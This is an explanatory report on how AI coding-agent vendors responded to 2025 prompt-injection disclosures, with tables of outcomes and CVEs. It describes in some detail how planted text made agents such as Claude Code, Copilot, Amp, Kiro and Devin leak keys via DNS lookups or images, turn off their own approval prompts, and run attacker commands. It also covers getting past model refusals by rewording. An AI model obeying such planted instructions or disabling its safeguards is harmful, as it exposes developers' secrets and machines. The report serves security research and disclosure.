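# How vendors of AI coding tools responded to reports of data leaks, and which risks they accept as intended behaviour

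## How coding agents leak data and how a report is judged

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools for a developer. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor run on the developer's machine, while Devin and Google's Jules run on cloud servers. All of them read text that strangers wrote, such as source files, bug reports and web pages. In 2025, security researchers showed in many products that an attacker can plant text there that makes the agent send out private code and passwords. Vendors fixed some leaks within days and described others as the product working as designed, although the two kinds can look much alike to an outsider.

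Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository (a project's folder of code and documents) and asks the agent to explain it. Along with ordinary code, one file contains instructions for the agent to find a key in the .env file, where many projects keep their passwords and access keys as plain text, and to include that key in a network request to a certain server. The agent reads the file and follows the instructions. The server's owner now has the key, while the developer gets an explanation of the repository and may notice nothing.

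### Why planted text works

Security researchers call the planted lines an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which the model then follows. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing, as Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. These attacks work because the model receives the developer's question, the vendor's standing instructions and the contents of the file as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and cannot reliably tell which part has authority. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted data.

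The developer often could not have seen the lines anyway. GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, never displays HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 4 more in README files, the introductions that projects write for visitors. One of the 43 was a plausible bug report submitted to Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. Its hidden text contained an instruction for the project's own agent to copy an access token to a place from which a later step could publish it.

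So the developer in the example would have to be unlucky, at least for now. Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers had stripped the HTML comments. But a patient attacker can do better. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red and ran its August 2025 series of daily disclosures, built almost the same leak as the one described above against Claude Code. He reports in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that the model refused his first, direct attempts but complied after he reworded the request.

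### Three conditions, and where a vendor can step in

An attacker can steal the key only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so a vendor can intervene in three places, though some are better than others.

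The untrusted text is the hardest to remove, because coding agents must read other people's text for much of their work. A vendor can strip invisible characters and comments, but visible instructions also work. Microsoft marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, for example by inserting a special character between words, and runs a classifier to detect known attack patterns. Microsoft calls these defences probabilistic, meaning that they make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. Willison criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through.

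Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach works better but is less convenient. When Rehberger tested Claude Code, it never asked permission to read files inside the project folder, and an agent that asked every time would be tiresome to use. Willison (2026), in his running collection of such attacks, recommends that developers give agents only keys to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does limited damage.

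That leaves the outbound channel, which is any feature that can carry data off the machine. Microsoft lists many of them. An image loaded from the attacker's server can carry the secret in its address, as can a link that the user clicks. A tool can post the secret to a public repository. Even whether the agent calls a particular tool can reveal one bit of information. Rehberger used a DNS lookup, the query a computer sends to turn a domain name into a numerical address. If the name contains the key, whoever runs that domain's name server receives it.

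Willison found that vendors who fixed such leaks promptly had usually done so by locking down the outbound channel. Such a block can be deterministic. A program that refuses to load images from unknown servers will do so however the attacker words the text. But the block has to be strict. Many agents have an allowlist, a list of commands or web domains they may use without asking the user, and Claude Code's list included all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish a model repository. *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, published by Vulners, describes the resulting flaw, which lasted until version 2.1.163.

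Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes the same process as a three-step sequence, which Rehberger calls the AI kill chain. The first step is prompt injection. In the second, the agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. For example, the agent can open the developer's .env file for an attacker who has no access to it. The third step is automatic tool invocation, in which the agent runs the harmful command without anyone's consent.

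That last link explains why so many disputes are about the approval prompt, which asks the user to permit an action before the agent takes it. In the example, an approval prompt would prevent the leak if the user read it. Willison (2025) points out in *The Summer of Johann* that attackers have bypassed the prompt by making the agent edit its own settings so that prompts no longer appear. Vendors have also reduced how often their agents prompt users. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which Claude Code takes many actions without prompting, the default on several of its plans (Willison, 2026).

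Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, extend the sequence to seven steps, beginning with injection. They advise defenders to assume injection will succeed and to break the chain at a later step.

### What happens to a report

Researchers usually report a flaw through coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the vendor privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Finding where to send a report can be difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy.

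Anthropic did have a process, and Rehberger's report on Claude Code, received on 26 May 2025, went through it quickly. After receiving a report, the vendor's staff triage it, which means they reproduce the behaviour and decide whether it is a vulnerability. They compare it with their threat model, the vendor's statement of which attackers and attacks the product is meant to withstand, and decide whether it crosses a security boundary, a limit the vendor undertakes to enforce. Anthropic decided that the behaviour Rehberger reported did cross a security boundary.

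A flaw that passes triage gets a severity score, normally under CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10 and is based on a short list of questions. In the case of CVE-2025-55284, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network, with low complexity and without an account. The victim only had to use the tool as usual. The possible loss of confidential data was high, but the attacker could not alter data or shut anything down. These answers gave the flaw a score of 7.1, or "high", in CVSS version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) gives the same flaw 7.5 under the older version 3 formula, so small differences between scores mean little.

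Anthropic said the flaw was fixed on 6 June, eleven days after the report. A CVE is a public identifier for a specific vulnerability, issued by a CVE Numbering Authority, which is often the vendor itself. GitHub, the authority that issued this one, reserved the number on 12 August, the day after Rehberger published his post. The CVE Program's record, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), appeared on 16 August, ten weeks after the fix. An advisory tells users which versions are affected and what to do. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) dates the entry in GitHub's advisory database to 18 August. The delay probably did little harm, since Claude Code updates itself.

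Anthropic has been able to issue its own CVE numbers since 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). This gives it the first say on whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists if the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to issue a number or fails to respond within 72 hours. A vendor's finding that there is no vulnerability carries more weight while the flaw is still private, because the researcher then has to open a dispute to challenge it.

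Vendors decide whether to pay a bounty separately from whether to fix a flaw. A bounty program pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. SecurityWeek reported that Google's program offers up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data from its AI products. In July 2026 Willison described a leak that Ayush Paul had found in the Claude chat product. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid nothing, saying it had already found the problem itself.

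### Six ways a case can end

- Fixed with a public identifier or advisory: the vendor changes the product and says so, as Anthropic did with the DNS leak.
- Fixed without public notice: the vendor changes the product and publishes nothing. Users of the old version never learn that their keys may have leaked. There will normally be no CVE either, because the rules forbid issuing one for a flaw that nobody is expected to make public.
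- Listed as a known issue: the vendor acknowledges the flaw publicly and therefore does not pay for it when someone reports it again. Google did this in November 2025 with data leaks in Antigravity, its coding editor, and said it was working on fixes.
- Declined as intended: the vendor accepts that the behaviour occurs but says the product is working as designed. *Takedown* (2025) describes 15 security issues that its researchers reported to makers of coding agents. Two ended in fixes with CVEs, and some vendors turned reports down as intended behaviour, largely because the attack starts from something the user asked the agent to do.
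- Declined because the user approved the action: the vendor points to an approval prompt, or to a trust dialog, the question some programs show when a folder is opened, asking whether the user trusts its contents. Whoever clicked "yes" accepted the risk, on this view, even if the question never mentioned that a key might leave the machine.
- Unanswered or unfixed at the deadline: Cognition, the maker of Devin, acknowledged one of Rehberger's reports in April 2025 and then answered none of his follow-up questions. He published after more than 120 days.

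Vendors do not use these labels consistently. The security company Zenity showed that a planted support ticket could make Cursor leak a token. Cursor called this "a known issue" and advised users to review each MCP server (a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol) before installing it. Despite the label, this response is closer to saying that the user had approved the connection.

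### One event, two descriptions

Two analysts could describe the leaked .env key differently and both be right. One might write that a file contained instructions and the model followed them. All language models sometimes do this, and nobody knows how to prevent it completely, so this description identifies no particular defect to repair. The other might write that the product sent a secret to an outside server without showing the approval prompt it is supposed to show. This describes the failure of a promised safeguard, which somebody can probably fix by changing a line of code or an entry in a list.

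Most of the institutions involved favour the second description. Microsoft says that prompt injection is "not necessarily a vulnerability" but becomes one when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration (moving private data to a place an attacker can read). According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group believes that most problems arise in the applications built around models. Researchers measure attacks similarly. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) plants a secret in a sealed test environment and counts an attack as successful only if the secret appears in a request to a mock server. It scores separately whether the agent warned the user.

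The CVE record for Claude Code fits this pattern. It gives the cause as "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and mentions the planted text only as something an attacker needs to exploit the flaw reliably. It also classifies the flaw as operating-system command injection, although the standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for prompt injection. According to CIRCL, 29 CVEs had referred to that entry by November 2026.

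How a report is judged also depends on which product the analyst has in mind. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reprints two replies to reports of an attack in which someone registers repository names that models tend to invent and waits for agents to fetch them. GitHub rejected the report because "no GitHub platform control is bypassed" and, in its view, the fault lay with the agents rather than GitHub.com. Google filed a bug and left its product team to decide whether a fix was needed.

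If a flaw counts as a vulnerability only when it breaks a vendor's promise, a vendor that promises less has fewer vulnerabilities. Claude Code's leak counted partly because Claude Code normally required approval before running commands, and an agent that never requires approval has no approval prompt to bypass. The CVE rules partly address this, because under them numbering authorities should treat surprising or poorly documented insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. But an authority may exempt a default that is well documented and widely known. The rules also generally don't count bypassing an already imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, and this exclusion seems to cover bypassing a model's refusals.

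Vendors are also less likely to fix a flaw when the fix would make the product less useful. Rehberger suggested removing four network commands from Claude Code's allowlist, which would give users an occasional extra permission prompt. Cutting a cloud agent off from the web would take away much of what its customers pay for. Willison reviewed the first half of the August 2025 series and thought the flaws still open were mostly ones that couldn't be fixed without a similar loss of usefulness.

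## The August 2025 reports and their outcomes

Much of the evidence on how vendors respond to these leaks comes from August 2025, when Rehberger published a post almost every day in a series called Month of AI Bugs. The posts showed how planted text could take over various AI products. He wrote on the series' home page, Embrace the Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), that he wanted to raise awareness of prompt injection and to draw attention to unresponsive vendors so that they would act. Because of that second aim, the series probably includes more unresponsive vendors than a random sample would.

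Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, of which 24 concern coding agents. The other five cover the ordinary ChatGPT chat product, Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server (a tool for agents, not itself an agent), deep research agents, the general-purpose agent Manus and, in the last post, a demonstration of a virus. Counting Manus as a coding agent would bring the total to 25. The 24 posts cover twelve products, with four on the editor Windsurf, three each on Amp, Devin, Jules and Amazon Q Developer, two on OpenHands, and one on each of the other six.

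### How Rehberger tested the agents

Rehberger usually began by getting the agent to print its system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions to the model and describes the agent's tools. He then considered which tools could do the most harm and whether the agent uses them without the developer's consent (Rehberger, 2025, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, conference slides).

Claude Code normally asked before running a command, but the researcher noticed that it ran `whoami`, which prints the user's name, without asking. He searched the program's code for that word and found the whole allowlist of commands that could run without approval. According to Embrace The Red, he then asked Claude which of these commands an attacker could misuse, and it identified four.

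He typically demonstrated the attack by writing a tiny C program with instructions in a comment, the easiest place to put them, and asking the agent to explain the file. If the Calculator application opened, the attack had run a program of his choosing. With several cloud agents, he also connected the machine to a server from which he could control it remotely.

The attacks took little effort to reuse on other products. Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that a demonstration the blog had built for Anthropic's computer-use agent worked on OpenHands once the file to download was swapped. The blog's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that an old image-leak demonstration also happened to work on Amp.

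Testing and reporting still took money and patience. The researcher at Embrace the Red paid $500 for 30 days' access to Devin, according to *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. He also had trouble finding out where to send a report about Amazon Q Developer. He emailed an address on the project's GitHub page, and after some back and forth AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sent him to its disclosure programme on HackerOne, according to Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*.

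### What the vendors did

The table sorts the reports by the latest known of the six outcomes, including advisories that vendors published after August. A fix counts as "without public notice" if neither Rehberger nor the vendor mentions a CVE or an advisory. "Leaks data" means the demonstration sent information out or exposed it, and "runs code" means the agent ran commands the attacker chose. All dates are in 2025.

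| Post | Product | Flaw | Reported | Outcome | CVE | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ChatGPT Codex | Runs code: malware from a domain on a preset allowlist | 10 June | Declined as intended | – | 53 to publication |
| 4 | Cursor | Leaks data: image inside a diagram | 30 June | Fixed with CVE | CVE-2025-54132 | 29 to fix |
| 5 | Amp | Runs code: agent edits its own settings | Early July | Fixed without public notice | – | "A few" to fix |
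| 6 | Devin | Runs code: downloads and starts malware | 6 April | Unanswered | – | 122 to publication |
| 7 | Devin | Leaks data: commands, browser, images | 6 April | Unanswered | – | 123 to publication |
| 8 | Devin | Leaks data: opens its files to the internet | 6 April | Unanswered | – | 124 to publication |
| 9 | OpenHands | Leaks data: image in the chat | 13 March | Unfixed at publication | – | 149 to publication |
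| 10 | OpenHands | Runs code: downloads and starts malware | 13 March | Unfixed at publication | – | 150 to publication |
| 11 | Claude Code | Leaks data: DNS lookup | 26 May | Fixed with CVE | CVE-2025-55284 | 11 to fix |
| 12 | GitHub Copilot | Runs code: agent edits its own settings | 29 June | Fixed with CVE | CVE-2025-53773 | 44 to fix |
| 13, 14 | Jules | Leaks data; runs code | – | Not counted | – | – |
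| 15 | Jules | Runs code: invisible instructions | 26 May | Unfixed at publication | – | 81 to publication |
| 16 | Amp | Leaks data: invisible instructions | 14 June | Fixed without public notice | – | No exact date |
| 17 | Amp | Leaks data: image in the chat | 14 June | Fixed without public notice | – | No exact date |
| 18 | Amazon Q Developer | Leaks data: DNS lookup | – | Fixed with advisory | – | – |
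| 19 | Amazon Q Developer | Runs code: command misclassified as harmless | 4 July | Fixed with advisory | – | 13 to fix |
| 20 | Amazon Q Developer | Runs code: invisible instructions | 5 July | Fixed with advisory | – | 12 to fix |
| 21–23, 28 | Windsurf | Leaks data; invisible instructions; missing MCP controls | – | Not counted | – | – |
| 26 | AWS Kiro | Runs code: agent edits its own settings | 15 July | Fixed with advisory | – | 21 to fix |
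| 27 | Cline | Leaks data | – | Not counted | – | – |

These counts cover only 17 of the 24 posts. Ten of the 17 reports ended in a fix. Three of those fixes came with a CVE, a single AWS bulletin covered another four, and the remaining three, all in Amp, had no public notice. Six reports were unanswered or unfixed when Rehberger published, and one vendor declined. None of the 17 ended as a known issue or with the vendor pointing to the user's approval.

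Vendors fixed flaws that leak data about as often as flaws that run an attacker's code. They fixed five of the eight data leaks and left three open. They also fixed five of the nine code-execution flaws, left three open and declined one.

The outcome depended far more on which vendor received the report. Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS, Sourcegraph (then the maker of Amp) and the maker of Cursor fixed everything in the table, while OpenAI, Google, Cognition and All Hands AI (the maker of OpenHands) had fixed nothing when the posts appeared. Because each vendor's outcomes were all the same, the evidence is closer to nine observations, one per vendor, than to 17. The three Devin posts, for example, all describe the same lack of response from Cognition.

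The first five vendors make agents that run on the developer's machine, and the other four make cloud agents, although OpenHands also runs locally. This fits Willison's point about fixes that make tools less useful. A simpler possible explanation is that local agents had approval prompts for an attacker to bypass, while cloud agents often had none. But Windsurf and Cline also run locally, and the counts leave out their five posts, so the pattern might not hold in a full count.

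The vendors that did fix things were fairly quick. The six fixes with exact dates took between 11 and 44 days, well inside the usual 90. The figures for the other reports mean less, because Rehberger had chosen August for all of them. Jules had only 81 days, although Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* adds that Google had accepted a report of the underlying weakness in February 2024. All Hands AI replied on the very day of the first OpenHands post, possibly because of an email the day before. (Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* counts 148 days for that report, one fewer than the calendar gives.)

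OpenAI closed the Codex report as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived, and Embrace the Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* gives no reason for the decision. "Declined as intended" seems the closest category, since internet access was off by default and OpenAI's documentation already warned about the risk of turning it on.

The repair rate of ten out of 17 can't be generalised to the whole industry, because Rehberger chose the products. Most of the dates come from his own account of the correspondence. Official records confirm many of the fixes, but there are no comparable records of vendors failing to respond, because vendors don't publish notices about reports they ignore.

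### Agents that change their own settings

GitHub Copilot, Amp and Kiro shared a design flaw that let each tool write files, including the one that held its own safety settings, without asking the developer.

Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the case in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Copilot saved its edits to disk before the developer could review them. Rehberger looked for settings in the project folder that an attacker would want to change and found an experimental one that approves every action automatically, which developers call "YOLO mode". The ordinary version of VS Code included this setting even though it was experimental.

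The developer had only asked Copilot a question about the code. The attack began when Copilot read a file with planted instructions. Copilot added one line to the settings file, which turned off the approval prompts immediately, without a restart. It then ran a command from the same planted text, which could contain different commands for Windows and macOS.

Rehberger reported this on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and asked whether he knew of more, so he looked again and found other risky files that Copilot could write to, including the one that defines a project's automatic tasks. Some weeks later Microsoft told him it had already been tracking the issue. At least two other people, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk, had found the same flaw, so it was evidently not hard to find, and a criminal could have found it too. Microsoft released the fix on 12 August with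 its monthly security updates.

MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) is the official record of CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The DNS leak in Claude Code affected only confidentiality but scored 7.5 under the same version of the formula. The scores are so close because Microsoft rated the Copilot attack as "local", meaning that it takes place on the victim's machine. If Microsoft had rated it as "network" and left the other ratings unchanged, the score would have been 8.8. Either rating is defensible, because a stranger writes the instructions on the internet and the agent follows them on the victim's laptop.

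The record lists Visual Studio 2022 as the only affected product, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different editor. A company that checks its software against the product field of such records would have found no mention of VS Code in this one.

Amp kept its settings in the user's own configuration file, outside the project folder. This is normally safer because most agents can write only inside that folder, but Embrace the Red's *Amp Code* explains that Amp could also write outside it. Planted text could make Amp add commands to its allowlist or add a new MCP server to its configuration. Adding a server was quicker because Amp ran the server's code immediately. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days.

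Rehberger tested Kiro, AWS's coding editor, on the day of its release, 15 July 2025, and found the same two routes. According to Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro*, one wildcard in the settings allowed every command, and code in a new MCP entry ran as soon as Kiro saved the file. He recommended that Kiro ask before writing files and keep its allowlist in the user's profile. The Amp case shows why moving the allowlist isn't enough if the tool can still write files without asking. AWS had fixed both routes by 5 August but issued no CVE, although Rehberger thought such flaws deserved at least a "high" rating.

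A project folder often contains the settings of several agents. An agent that cannot change its own settings might still change another's, for example by adding a command to the other agent's allowlist. Protecting only the vendor's own files does not prevent this.

### The CVE that AWS refused

Attackers could exploit Amazon Q Developer, AWS's other coding agent, without getting it to change any settings. The agent ran commands without approval if AWS had classified them as read-only. One of these was find, a standard program for locating files that can also start any other program. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* shows that planted text could make the agent use find to run whatever the attacker wanted.

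AWS fixed this on 17 July, apparently by moving `find` to a category that requires approval. It then asked Rehberger to wait four weeks so that it could assign a CVE and both sides could publish together. The day before his post appeared, AWS told him there would be no CVE, because the attack "first requires system compromise". He couldn't tell what this meant, and it seems wrong, since the attack started with a comment in a source file and only then led to control of the system.

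AWS (2025) gave a different reason in its 7 October bulletin about the posts on Amazon Q and Kiro, writing that the issues "require an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file". This is accurate, but a developer who asks about a stranger's file doesn't know that it is malicious. The Copilot attack required the same user actions, and Microsoft assigned it a CVE. Amazon Q users received an official explanation 82 days after the fix.

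### Why running a command means sending any data

Every code-execution flaw in the table could also leak data, even where Rehberger only demonstrated launching a calculator, because a developer's machine has standard programs that send web requests. If the tool blocks those programs by name, the agent can often write a short script that opens a connection instead. In Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Devin's first attempts to send the data failed with errors, and the agent corrected the request on its own until it worked.

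An attacker who can run programs also gains access to more data. An image leak sends out what the agent has read into the conversation, whereas a program can read any file that the user's account can open, including keys for other projects. It can also install malware that stays after the session ends. Blocking images or DNS commands in the agent does little against an attacker who can already run anything.

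A sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent, prevents only some of the harm. OpenHands runs each conversation in its own container, so a destructive command cannot damage the developer's laptop. But its developers acknowledge that the agent inside still has the source code and a program for sending web requests. To prevent the leak, something outside the agent has to restrict its network connections to domains where an attacker cannot rent a server.

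Rehberger finished the series with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that combined four of the code-execution flaws. When a developer asked an agent about code containing the planted text, the agent started a program that looked for the developer's other repositories, copied the text into them and uploaded the changes to GitHub. Colleagues who downloaded those repositories could infect their own machines in the same way. The text contained separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro, so it worked whichever of them the next developer used. Rehberger added an approval step to keep the virus within his test repositories. Microsoft, Sourcegraph and AWS had fixed the flaws before he published it.

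### What changed after August

Several of these outcomes have since changed. Cursor's fix was incomplete, and MITRE's *Cursor* (2025), published on 3 October, assigns a second number, CVE-2025-61589, with a score of 5.9. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589* lists versions 1.6 and below as affected and mentions bypasses that the first fix had missed. OpenAI had given Rehberger no update on the leak he reported in October 2024, described in Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, but his December 2025 slides list it as fixed.

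Google had not dealt with invisible instructions by then. These are written in characters that a model can read but a screen doesn't display, and Rehberger found that Gemini 3 still followed them. Google could remove the characters before they reach the model. Sourcegraph apparently did this in Amp, and Embrace the Red's *Amp Code* calls the fix simple and effective. This case doesn't fit well with the idea that vendors leave flaws open only when fixing them would reduce a tool's usefulness too much.

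Configuration files have remained a weak point. In July 2026, Intezer (2026) showed that a malicious MCP configuration could again get past Kiro's approval step and run code, almost a year after AWS's fix. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes similar attacks on several vendors' command-line tools. A related flaw in Amazon Q in 2026 let a configuration file in a downloaded repository steal a developer's AWS credentials. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon now requires explicit approval before any MCP server starts. A second flaw from the same audit received CVE-2026-12958, so AWS's refusal in 2025 did not become a general policy for Amazon Q.

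In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a conference paper from February 2026, Rehberger describes vendor responses ranging from rapid fixes with CVEs to late fixes or none. He blames recurring design failures, above all reliance on the model's output as a security control. For example, Amazon Q's model, Claude, often refused to download files from a stranger's server until Rehberger found a disguised request that it accepted.

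The paper argues more broadly that the industry increasingly treats insecure designs as normal and passes the responsibility to users. It warns of a "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a risky practice because nothing terrible has happened yet. For example, when Rehberger showed Anthropic in 2024 that its computer-use agent would download and run malware, Anthropic closed the report because its disclaimer already mentioned the risk. GitHub also relies on users to some extent. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin could reliably trick even the most resistant model he tested in Copilot Chat, and that the user's attention therefore remained critical.

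The word "increasingly" is harder to support, because one summer's reports cannot show a trend, and in more than half of the counted cases the vendor changed the product instead of telling users to be careful.

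## Secrets sent in DNS lookups: Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer and Cline

In 2025, Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer and the open-source coding agent Cline ran certain network commands without an approval prompt, which an attacker could use to steal a key through a DNS lookup. Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability and gave it a CVE. AWS also fixed it, but didn't tell customers until ten weeks later and issued no CVE. Cline took two months to answer the report and may never have made a specific fix.

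### How a lookup delivers the secret

Suppose an attacker owns the domain attacker.example and runs the name server that answers queries for it. The planted text makes the agent put a key in front of that domain, which gives a name like secret.attacker.example, and then run a command that looks the name up. The developer's computer sends the query to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for many computers and usually belongs to an employer or internet provider. Resolvers store recent answers, but nobody has looked up this name before, so the resolver has to query the attacker's server. That server receives the full name, including the key, and can log it.

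A DNS lookup can leak a secret even when it fails. Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) describes a test in which Cline put a key into a domain name and ran ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Ping returned a "name not found" error, and the output of Cline's model described the command as failed. By then, the lookup had already sent the key to the name server, where the attacker could read it in the log.

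A firewall that blocks connections to unfamiliar servers may not stop these lookups, because the developer's computer only contacts its usual resolver. Most security monitoring also treats DNS as harmless background traffic, according to SecurityBuzz's *How a Single DNS Loophole Exposes AI Agents to Command-and-Control Attacks*. The article is about another AWS service, which runs code for AI agents. The service's sandbox mode was supposed to isolate the code but still allowed some DNS lookups.

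A DNS lookup can carry only a little data, though. Each part of a domain name can hold at most 63 characters, and the whole name only about 250. A short access key fits into one lookup, but a large source file would need hundreds.

### Why ping seemed safe

Ping, nslookup, host and dig are standard tools for diagnosing network problems. They don't change files or install anything, so asking developers to approve each use would seem needlessly annoying.

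Amazon Q's code reflected this reasoning. AWS had put ping in the same "readonly" category as `find`, and the other categories include "mutate" and "destructive", according to Embrace the Red. These categories describe what a command does to the developer's machine, so they work well for commands that delete files but not for commands that leak secrets.

Claude Code's allowlist had the same gap, although Anthropic clearly knew that network commands could be risky. Rehberger's slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, show that curl, a common program for sending web requests, did require approval. Perhaps whoever wrote the list thought of a DNS lookup only as requesting information and overlooked that the request itself can contain data.

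Cline had the model fill in a field for every command, stating whether the user had to approve it. With the default settings, Cline then ran any command that the model had marked as not needing approval. Cline's standing instructions told the model to require approval for "network operations", which should have covered ping, but Mindgard found that the model did not require it.

### Three responses to nearly the same flaw

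The table includes the related Amazon Q report about `find`, the file-search command that could start other programs, because AWS dealt with both flaws in one bulletin. All dates are in 2025. Rehberger dates the `find` report to 4 July in his blog post and 5 July in his slides.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Vendor's public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, DNS | 26 May | 6 June | CVE on 16 August |
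| Amazon Q Developer, DNS | – | 29 July | Bulletin without a CVE on 7 October |
| Amazon Q Developer, `find` | 4 or 5 July | 17 July | Bulletin without a CVE on 7 October |
| Cline, DNS | 27 August | Unclear; the attack failed on 31 October | None when Mindgard published on 18 November |

### Claude Code: a promise with a faulty exception

Anthropic could accept the Claude Code report without deciding what to do about prompt injection in general. Claude Code was supposed to ask for approval before running commands, but its allowlist let ping, nslookup, host and dig run without it. Embrace The Red proposed removing these four from the list. Few coding tasks need a DNS lookup, so most developers would hardly notice the change. The fix also didn't require judging whether a comment in a stranger's file was malicious.

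Relying on the model to refuse would have been a poor alternative. In tests, Claude refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use, but it accepted a domain that Rehberger owned. An attacker would have no reason to use a well-known testing domain, so the refusals mostly hindered researchers. Rehberger also got Claude to leak environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to running programs, which often include access keys.

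### Amazon Q Developer: the same repair, described differently

AWS also began asking for approval before these commands ran. But its October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), describes the flaw as depending much more on the user's actions. AWS wrote that the DNS leak "requires a developer to accept a prompt-injected suggestion" and could send out "metadata".

Both phrases make the flaw sound less serious than it was. AWS acknowledged in the same sentence that the command ran without confirmation, so the developer seems to have accepted nothing beyond asking the agent a question. "Metadata" is also a strange word for the contents of a lookup, which can include any short text the agent can read. In his slides, Rehberger describes the leak as the same exploit he had used on Claude Code to take a key from the .env file.

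For the other flaw, the bulletin lists `grep` and `echo` as well as `find`. `echo` only prints text, but the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) can send that text into a file. In Mindgard's attack on Cline, planted text made the agent use `echo` to add lines to a harmless script, and Cline later ran the altered script. An allowlist that checks only command names will miss commands that are safe alone but may be unsafe in combination.

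AWS released the two fixes twelve days apart, so a developer who installed the 17 July version was still exposed to the DNS leak until 29 July. A third flaw, in which Amazon Q followed invisible instructions, has conflicting fix dates. The bulletin lists it with the 17 July release, but according to Embrace the Red, AWS reported it to Rehberger as resolved on 8 August. The 17 July release may have dealt only with the commands that hidden text could trigger.

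AWS also told Rehberger in August that it would publish neither an advisory nor a CVE for the invisible-text flaw. It reversed its decision on the advisory with the October bulletin. Some of the confusion may have arisen because AWS's reporting process wasn't ready for such reports. AWS had no public bounty program, and the HackerOne program to which it sent him didn't yet cover its AI products.

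But AWS could publish a notice about the same extension quickly when it wanted to. On 23 July, six days after quietly fixing `find`, it issued *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), with a CVE (CVE-2025-8217). The bulletin concerned an access token with excessive permissions in the extension's build system, which is a conventional security failure. AWS seems to have hesitated over the prompt injection reports because of how it classified them, since it had already decided that the behaviour was worth changing.

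### Cline: an answer after two months

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found four flaws in Cline within two days. One was the DNS leak, two others let an attacker run code, and the last was an error message that revealed which model Cline was offering under a code name. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) gives 27 August as the date of the report, which Mindgard sent to Cline through GitHub's private reporting channel.

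After three follow-up emails got no response, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn whether anyone had a contact at Cline. Cline's vice-president of engineering wrote back the next day, 29 October, acknowledging the flaws and saying Cline had dealt with the error message. The executive said Cline would update its documentation and guidance for the three prompt injection flaws, but didn't commit to changing the program. Mindgard replied that Cline should fix these flaws itself instead of relying on the defences in other companies' models. Mindgard got no answer to that, or to two later emails saying it would publish.

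On 31 October, Mindgard repeated its attacks on version 3.35.0 and all of them failed. In the DNS test, the model pointed out the prompt injection and declined to follow it. It also recognised the malicious command in the second test. In the third, it ignored the planted instructions without commenting on them. Mindgard cautioned that it hadn't examined the new version thoroughly and that variations of the attacks might still work.

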